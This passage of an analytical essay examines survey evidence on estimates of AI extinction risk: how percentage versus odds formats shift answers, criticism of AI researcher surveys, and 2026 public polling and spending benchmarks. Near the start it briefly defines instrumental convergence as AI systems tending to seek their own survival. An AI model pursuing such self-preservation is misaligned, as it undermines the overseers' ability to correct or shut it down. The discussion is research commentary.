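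Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew well or fairly well what "instrumental convergence" meant, which is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. But familiarity with the research correlated only weakly with respondents' views. The strongest correlation, between knowing that term and rejecting the claim that we can always turn AI off, was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no correlation with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. When Field gave respondents short articles to read, their views hardly changed. Worried people may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and about 10% of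 the people Field emailed replied.

People who disagree about the risk may still partly agree about what to do. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth said both. They may think that the risk is smaller than the headlines suggest but still large enough to work on.

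For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the project traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If so, the median estimate mostly reflects which kinds of people took part. A listener could still learn something from it, but she would have to decide whose general outlook she trusts, and more estimates wouldn't settle that.

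Some of the disagreement is about events that people will be able to observe. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts judged a catastrophe by 2050 to be five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

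## Whether stated probabilities show what people believe

People can be said to react too little or too much to a 10% chance of extinction only if they believe the 10%, or at least hold some number that their reaction can be compared with. Similarly, the advice to mix an expert's figure with one's own only works for people who have a figure of their own. Survey answers may not show that people hold such figures. Most people will name a percentage if a researcher asks for one, but when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in a different way, the typical answer fell by a factor of more than half a million.

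### The same sample in percentages and in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a stand-in for the public. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so they looked quite sensible.

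In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The institute then asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Group | How the institute asked | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
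|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates | "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 164 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance is an expected loss of about 273. The hospital software fault had an expected loss of 500. Based on expected loss, these graduates should have cared hundreds of thousands of times more about extinction by AI than about the hospital fault if we use their percentages, but only about half as much if we use their odds.

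The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so nobody can tell which caused the fall. To find out, researchers would also have to test two other versions of the question. One would ask for percentages after showing the same examples as percentages (lightning becomes about 0.0003%). The other would ask for "1 in X" with no examples, or only with familiar ones such as a die landing on five.

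My guess would be unhelpful here without that experiment, but the examples could easily have mattered.

Both medians were close to the chance of a newborn becoming president. A respondent could reach such a number by judging extinction a little less likely than that, without estimating its probability. There is no particular reason to think this comparison is a good one. The chance of becoming president can be calculated from the number of births and presidents, but there are no comparable data for extinction.

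Either set of answers could misrepresent what the graduates believed. The percentages may be too high because 1% feels like the smallest ordinary answer. Answering in odds made people think about very small numbers, but the examples about lightning and presidents may have pushed their answers too low. It's also possible that the graduates had no definite belief for either method to measure.

Medians may also make the change look larger than it was. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same wording, each with over 200 people from the same online marketplace, but one had a median of 1% and the other 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. (The write-up elsewhere gives the lower figure as 0.0001%, which would make the difference 10,000-fold.) The means in Greenberg's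 surveys varied much less, from 11% to 18%.

This can happen when many people give a tiny probability, many others give 1% or more, and few answer in between. Suppose 51 people out of 100 say 1% and 49 say one in 10 million, so the median is 1%. If two people switch from the higher answer to the lower one, the median drops to one in 10 million. So the 750,000-fold fall doesn't mean that a typical graduate's answer fell by that much. But a handful of people could have caused it only if the split was unusually even, so the institute's result is probably more than an accident of this kind.

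### Why the answers are unstable

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed a percentage into a blank. When asked for the chance of extinction within 50 years, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed anything in between. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 would have had to type 0.01, and hardly anyone did. Many who typed 0 may therefore have meant "very unlikely" rather than "impossible", and many who typed 1 may also have meant "very unlikely".

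A reader of the survey suggested that people choose a number that roughly matches how unlikely something feels, and that 1% feels like the bottom of the scale. This would also explain why respondents' median confidence in their 50-year estimates was 80 out of 100, even though 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Respondents may have been sure that extinction was very unlikely without being sure of any particular number.

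When people turn a feeling about risk into a probability, their answer may depend largely on the scale they are offered. Someone who thinks an outcome is very unlikely might answer 1% on a percentage scale but one in a million when asked for odds of "1 in X". Most percentages in everyday life, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, are well within the range from 1 to 99. People mostly hear odds of one in a large number when the subject is a lottery or a freak accident. A chance of 0.1% therefore sounds small and a chance of 1 in 1,000 sounds rather large, although they are equal.

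A related explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they already have in mind, even if it has nothing to do with the question. The range from 1 to 99 could raise estimates of extinction risk, and an example of 1 in 10 million could lower them. Unlike translation, anchoring would affect people who do have a rough estimate of their own. The institute's results fit either explanation.

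Verbal labels can also distort people's answers. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in four countries in 2013 about the chance of human extinction within 100 years. Their lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and they labelled 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". A respondent who thought extinction was only slightly possible could therefore have been recorded as giving it a 20% chance. In that survey, 24% put the chance at half or more, compared with 13% of the people who typed their own percentage in 2018. The labels may explain only part of this difference, because the samples and years also differed.

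People also favour round numbers. The 2018 medians were 1% for 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. Taken literally, the first two imply that the risk in the second half-century is about four times the risk in the first. People may have expected technology to become more dangerous, or they may have moved up to the next familiar number when the period got longer. The same people answered all three questions, so they may also have adjusted their answers to look reasonable together.

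An answer of "fifty-fifty" can mean "I don't know". Of the 2018 respondents, 30% put the chance of extinction within 500 years at 50% or more. Presumably some of them expect extinction and others have no idea, but their answers look alike. If many people use 50% this way, their answers raise the mean a good deal. This habit doesn't explain the institute's result well, however, because the institute's list of examples included a coin toss, at 1 in 2, so respondents could still give that answer.

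The choice of verb in a question seems to affect people's answers far less than the choice of scale does. In 2018, half of the respondents read that humans might "go extinct" and the rest read that humans might "be wiped out", and their answers did not differ significantly.

### What a median hides

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults in June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After weighting the answers to represent the adult population, it estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. But the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

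Americans' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI ranged widely, so the median of 15% is a poor guide to what a typical American thinks. The lower half of the answers were all 15% or less, so their mean was between 0% and 15%. The overall mean of 26% is the average of the two halves' means, so the upper half's mean must have been between 37% and 52%. A large group of people thought extinction by AI was very unlikely, and another large group thought it was not much less likely than a coin landing heads, or gave an answer of that size because they didn't know.

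Newspapers could therefore report Americans' estimate of the chance as 1% (the most common answer), 15% (the median) or 26% (the mean), and all three would be correct. The expected losses would range from 82 million lives to 2.1 billion. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution. It also warns that people may not understand what their stated probabilities imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on the question's wording and the answer options.

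In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a question similar to the June one but had them answer in words. When asked about extinction by AI within 10 years, 66% chose "not at all likely", and 46% chose it for 50 years. If people meant zero by "not at all likely", about half should have answered 0% in June, but only 13% did.

If the people least worried about AI are the same on both scales, the 46% who would say "not at all likely" include people whose percentage answers were close to 15%. This mismatch may partly reflect differences between the surveys. The June question covered 77 years rather than 50, and the June survey also showed people the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, which could have raised the estimates of anyone who read it first. Still, the comparison suggests that some people who would call extinction "not at all likely" will give it a probability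 of several per cent when asked for a percentage.

Word scales are no more consistent with one another. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, 44% of Americans called extinction by AI "very" or "somewhat" likely. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 22% called it at least "moderately likely" within 50 years and 9% within 10 years. YouGov set no deadline, so some of its respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. The wording might also explain the difference, since "somewhat likely" is easier to agree to than "moderately likely".

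People might also hide what they think for fear of seeming hysterical or naive. Rethink Priorities tested for this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people attribute to others views they would rather not admit to. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, compared with the 9% who gave this answer for themselves. The gap could reflect some concealment, or people may overestimate how worried others are. Either way, it is much smaller than the differences between response formats.

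### Wording in the surveys of AI researchers

The same difficulty affects the AI Impacts surveys, which supply the best-known expert figures. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of many questions and kept each researcher to one framing throughout. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers is good evidence that the wording caused it.

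The general question, about future AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, had a median answer of 5%. A version about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI had a median of 10%. These medians can't both describe what researchers as a group believe, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference is tiny compared with the graduates' 600,000-fold change, but it is as large as the rise in the general question's median from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

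Wording had a bigger effect on researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation looks like a set of tasks, so the dates should be similar. The 69-year gap is hard to explain even if, as some people argue, a job involves more than its tasks.

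Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

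Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Her overall probability of catastrophe from such machines is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. A journalist who quotes her 10% without the condition makes her estimate look five times as high as it is. The general extinction question did not include this condition, so the objection applies less to the 5% than to some other results. But a researcher who has just answered several questions about superhuman machines may still have them in mind when she answers the extinction question.

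Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. Vague questions make answers harder to interpret, since two people who both say 5% may be imagining different events. But specifying a mechanism wouldn't necessarily produce lower estimates, since the version that mentioned loss of control produced higher ones.

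Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In response to the suspicion that her group is biased, she said she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint that the framing affects the results, or his doubt that most respondents analyse the question carefully before they choose a number. More than a third of researchers gave at least 10% in each of the randomly assigned versions of the extinction question, which answers part of the complaint about framing. But every version asked for a percentage, so nobody knows how the researchers would have answered in odds.

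### Whether experts are less affected

After the institute published the graduates' answers, one of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that the response format would affect the people in the tournament less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The prediction is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be very large. If the change of format affected the experts a thousand times less than the graduates, it would still divide the experts' median estimate for extinction by AI by 600, from 3% to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

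Some indirect evidence suggests that superforecasters, at least, don't treat 1% as the lowest answer they can give. More than a tenth of them put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below one in 5 million, even though the tournament asked for percentages. Most of the AI experts gave answers between one in 1,000 and near certainty, but some also gave extremely small numbers for extinction by 2030. People willing to enter such small numbers have less need to round up to 1%, but they might still answer differently in another format.

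Barbara Mellers, a psychologist, Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and their colleagues found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when they replaced forecasters' numbers with phrases or a few broad categories. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Skilled forecasters' fine distinctions therefore carry information when the question is about geopolitics and the answer soon becomes known, but questions about extinction meet neither condition. Forecasters who are accurate in percentages may also give inconsistent answers when asked for odds.

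The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked participants' answers to 38 near-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. This helps in deciding whom to trust on events a few years away, but the study didn't test the response format either. Its results may also be a poor guide to how people answer questions about 2100, because the participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones, where they could soon have been embarrassed by a wrong answer.

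The institute acknowledged the problem with small probabilities in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). People usually ignore a very unlikely event, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it. A survey about extinction can't avoid this effect, because its questions make people think about extinction.

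The institute planned to test whether top forecasters could judge very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and how accurate they were in simulated worlds where the researchers would know the true probabilities. Another idea was to ask only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking first for an order of magnitude (tenths, hundredths, thousandths and so on) and then for a more exact figure. That would keep 1% from looking like the bottom of the scale, though the list of options could also anchor people's answers.

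The institute does not appear to have published results from this plan. In September 2024 its research director, Ezra Karger, still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). By late 2025 the institute was testing framing effects in its regular expert panel. So researchers have so far assumed, but not shown, that experts' estimates of extinction would stay much the same if the format changed.

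The institute also misreported some of that panel's answers as probabilities. It had described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. But a predicted share of the panel is different from the probability of a scenario. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario answers 30%, and so does someone who is only 51% sure. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

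### What the answers are still good for

The graduates attributed a similar share of the overall danger to AI whether they answered in percentages or in odds, even though their median estimate of that danger was 750,000 times lower in odds. In percentages, the medians were 2% for AI and 5% for all causes, which puts AI's share at 40%. In odds, they were 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million, which puts it at half. These shares give only a rough idea of what individuals think, because they come from dividing one median by another. Still, a method that can't reliably measure the size of a risk can show how people compare it with other risks.

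Rankings are reliable for the same reason. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. YouGov had people rate each cause separately, and nuclear weapons again came first among specific causes, with AI below asteroids. Later work by Rethink Priorities also found much less concern about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. The agreement between different methods suggests that people did rank the risks this way at the time, though the order may have changed since, given how much attention AI has had. But percentages can hide a ranking. The graduates' median estimate was 2% for both nuclear war and AI as causes of extinction by 2100, possibly because 2% was a convenient small number for each.

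Differences between people's answers to the same question also carry some information, but they are a weak guide to what else a person thinks. In the 2018 survey, people who gave higher chances of extinction were more likely to say that the government should make preventing it a priority. The correlations were 0.18 or 0.19, so the estimates accounted for less than 4% of the variation in those views. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, people who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction were also more likely to support a pause in some AI research.

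Changes over time can be meaningful if researchers keep the wording, format and recruitment method the same. Greenberg's two surveys show that relying on the median is risky even then. When answers bunch at 1%, 5% and 10%, the median can stay the same for years and then double because a few people changed their answers. The share of people who give at least 10% would be a steadier measure, since a few changed answers would shift it only slightly. The rise from 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts surveys would be more convincing if that share had also grown.

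Comparing different groups is riskier, even within one format, because the format may affect one group more than the other. In percentages, the graduates looked more worried about AI than the superforecasters, at 2% against 0.38%. If the institute had asked both groups for odds after showing the ten examples, and the superforecasters had kept to 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, the graduates would have looked far less worried, with an estimate more than 100,000 times lower.

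## Whether concern leads to proportionate action

Most pollsters who asked Americans about AI in the autumn of 2026 gave them verbal answer choices instead of percentages. This avoids some problems with surveys of p(doom), but it provides no probability for calculating expected harm. Large majorities of respondents were worried and wanted AI companies to slow down. Far fewer wanted them to stop, and hardly anyone named AI among the issues that mattered most to them.

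### What Americans told pollsters

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned. The poll asked Americans how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a poll on how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which people rated extinction alongside dangers such as hacking.

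Other pollsters asked more about the pace of development. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad (results in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The summary in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives no percentages.

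| Poll (2026) | Sample of US adults | Danger | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 | 17% destruction almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most worry that AI will harm people on its own | Slow down; very few want a complete stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 73% worry that companies do too little to prevent serious harm | 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad |
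| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Size not given | 38% very concerned about human survival, 35% somewhat | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC, reported 8 October | Size not given | About 80% call human control of AI highly important | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 33% see a high risk of extinction | Two-thirds say the government regulates too little |

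(The 22% comes from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and the last two Quinnipiac figures from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report.)

Whether these figures show a gap between worry and action depends on what counts as worry. In the Politico poll, more people wanted a pause (48%) than thought the risk was at least significant (37%). But 63% saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 15% of Americans saw that much risk and didn't choose a pause. The result in Quinnipiac's poll also depends on which answers are compared. Fewer people wanted to stop (30%) than were very concerned (38%), but slightly more wanted to stop or slow down (77%) than were concerned at all (73%).

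Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between two policies at a time. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Someone who prefers standards to a ban may be complacent about extinction, or may think that standards would be enough to prevent it.

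Question wording also explains some of the high levels of concern in polls. Early in 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% followed months of bad news about AI, but its question was also easier to agree with, because a person can think AI "could potentially" threaten survival without expecting it to.

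Most voters wanted to slow AI down well before the warnings of September. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of voters wanted slower development and 8% wanted it faster, in a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI progress and could read the same expert estimates. If people were responding mainly to the estimates, we would expect concern to have risen among conservatives too.

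### What comes to mind unprompted

Asking about extinction by AI suggests the idea to people who may never have considered it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, avoids this by asking Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey.

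The latest survey had 300 participants, so chance could move the result by about five points either way. The rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be. The observatory's author calls the method rough and says some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. He still prefers it to asking for a probability, because many people will give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they see no danger in AI. A reader pointed out that someone who names AI third on a list may not think it at all likely to kill everyone.

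Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). A year earlier, 17% picked AI when YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from. The list seems to have raised the share for AI in particular, since the share for climate change was lower with a list (38%) than without one, partly because people gave fewer answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that either AI doesn't occur to people until someone mentions it, or it does but they think it would look silly to write down.

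### AI among voters' other concerns

The clearest evidence that believing in AI risk doesn't lead people to prioritize it predates the September warnings. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

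By subtraction, about 2% of voters both believed that AI would probably end humanity and ranked it first or second. Roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be a few points larger or smaller, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether voters ranked AI first or second. It would be too strong to say that those who ranked it lower don't care, because voters had only two choices and worries such as rent and a parent's health care could use up both.

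By the midterm elections in November 2026, AI had become a voting issue, mainly because of data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. But when voters leaving the polls were asked for their most important issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Most Republicans also disliked the idea of a local data centre, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

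Many Americans fear AI, but often for reasons other than extinction. Chapman University included AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time in April 2026, with 1,221 respondents. According to Gazzetta's Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9% were afraid of AI harming politics, the third most common fear, and 49.7% of AI harming the economy, the seventh. Corrupt officials came first with 61.1%. In October's ABC poll, 33% rated extinction as a high risk, the lowest share for any danger, compared with 73% for hacking, 65% for job losses and 54% for greater inequality. People who want AI regulated may therefore be reacting to losses far smaller than 820 million lives, and their support for a slowdown is weak evidence of how they would respond to p(doom) alone.

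### A benchmark from the value of a statistical life

Economists' standard way to put a monetary value on a risk of death is the value of a statistical life, which they estimate largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Governments use it to decide whether, for example, a safer road junction is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million. At that value, 10,000 people would each give up $1,370 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

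A 10% risk over ten years works out at a yearly risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05%.

Multiplying by $13.7 million gives about $144,000 per person per year. American GDP per head was about $86,000 in 2024, so on this calculation each American should give up about 1.7 times that amount every year to remove the risk.

Nobody can do that, which shows that the method has gone beyond its limits. A worker who gives up $1,370 out of $86,000 lives almost as well as before, so the last dollar hurts about as much as the first. Someone who gives up half her income has to cut back on food and housing, and each further dollar hurts much more. One simple correction assumes that every equal percentage cut in income hurts equally. The largest share of income a person would then pay to remove a yearly risk p is

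1 − e^(−p·V/y)

Here V is the value of a statistical life and y is income.

| Risk over ten years | Yearly risk | Simple multiplication, per person per year | As a share of GDP per head | Share after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | $144,000 | 167% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.10% | $13,800 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $1,370 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The estimate in the bottom row is fairly reliable, because a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is about the size of the job risks used to derive the $13.7 million figure. The top row is less reliable, because its risk is about a hundred times larger and the 81% depends on a guess about how people would feel after losing most of their income. But someone who thinks the insiders exaggerate the risk a hundredfold would still get a benchmark of over $1,000 a year for every American.

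The benchmark may also be too low, because it measures what people would pay to avoid their own deaths while everyone else lives on. A parent might pay a good deal more to prevent a disaster that would also kill her children. However, a more serious problem is that nobody can buy the complete removal of the risk, so the right sum would be lower.

### Jones's model of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

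In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. Money spent on safety makes life a little worse now and raises the chance that people will be alive later. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar does equal good either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · V

The left side is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption, c. On the right, δ(x) is the chance of extinction that remains after spending x on safety, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of safety spending reduces that chance, and V is the value of surviving. Jones assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and he allows that some of the risk may be impossible to remove. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

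The weak point in the calculation is δ′(x), because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of spending would reduce the risk. The table below shows how much the result depends on it. The figures come from a simplified version of Jones's calculation, not from his paper. This version uses the American values above and assumes that each year's spending reduces only that year's risk, and that each additional 1% of GDP removes the same proportion of the remaining risk.

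| Risk over ten years | Best yearly budget if 1% of GDP removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 10% | If it removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% of GDP | 25% of GDP | 7% of GDP |
| 1% | Nothing | 4.5% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| 0.1% | Nothing | Nothing | 0.1% of GDP |

At a 10% risk, the best budget for safety work is smaller when the work is very effective, because a modest sum removes most of the danger. The best budget at that risk is zero if spending 1% of GDP would remove less than about 0.6% of the danger. Someone who believes Evan Hubinger's estimate could consistently oppose any spending, but only if she thinks it would remove almost none of the danger.

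The budgets of about a quarter of GDP aren't serious proposals. They depend on the same guess about very poor years as the 81% figure, and no country could hire enough competent people to spend that much on AI safety. The lower rows are more useful for judging real budgets.

### What the world spends

One per cent of American GDP was about $290 billion in 2024. The best-known estimate of actual spending, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

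The 2020 estimate is badly out of date. Governments have since set up AI safety institutes, and the leading companies have their own safety teams. There is no complete count of current spending, partly because safety work is hard to separate from what companies would do anyway to improve their products. But even if the world now spends $1 billion a year, twenty times the 2020 estimate, that is still about 1/290 of what Jones's minimum would require from the United States alone.

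People can also respond to a risk by giving up output rather than spending money, and forgone output made up most of Jones's 4% in the pandemic. A pause in AI development would work in the same way. It would delay medicines and profits, and those losses wouldn't appear in any safety budget. The 48% who told Public First they wanted a pause were asking for something potentially far more expensive than a research programme, though the question didn't include a cost.

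### Explaining the gap

Americans who see a danger in AI may still want its benefits. The 31% who chose continued development in the Politico poll had first read that advanced AI could have significant benefits, and CBS News says that most people expect medical and scientific breakthroughs. But in the ABC poll, only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive and 13% that it would create many jobs. Expected benefits therefore seem to explain why people prefer slowing down to stopping better than they explain why governments spend so little on safety.

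The same poll suggests a conflict between private and public interests. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society. Someone who holds both views has a reason to keep using AI whatever she thinks of the risk, because if she stopped alone, she would lose those benefits without making anyone noticeably safer.

Rivalry with China is the explanation that pollsters have tested most directly, but it poorly explains what the public wants. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI. When people have to choose, however, far more choose safety. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% favored safe and responsible development, while 23% favored staying ahead of other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports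 that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority would accept stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

Many people want both AI safety and competition with China. El Balad reports that 81% in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of keeping the lead in AI, and that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Those shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents held both views. Many of them may hope for a slowdown that leaves America ahead. Rivalry with China explains the government's behavior much better than the public's. President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

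Free-riding can also stop a country from acting on its concern. A country that pays to make AI safer protects everyone, so each country would prefer the others to pay. Suppose a country with 3% of the world economy faces a 10% risk, and spending 1% of world GDP would remove a tenth of the danger. In the simplified model, the best budget would be 25% of GDP if all countries paid together. If the country acts alone, spending 1% of its own GDP removes only about 0.3% of the danger. It would have to remove at least 0.6% to be worthwhile, so the country's best budget is zero, even if every citizen believes in the risk and fears it.

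A country with a fifth of the world economy would still gain by acting alone, so free-riding is a weaker excuse for inaction by the United States or China. Opinion polls can hardly detect free-riding, because a citizen who hopes that others will bear the cost can sincerely tell a pollster that she wants AI slowed down. People outside America worry about AI too. In a survey of 1,800 Russians on 3–6 November, reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% said that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified. Future surveys could usefully ask people in several countries whether they would accept a slowdown if the other countries refused one.

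Many people also doubt that anyone in power would handle the problem well. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Even so, two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

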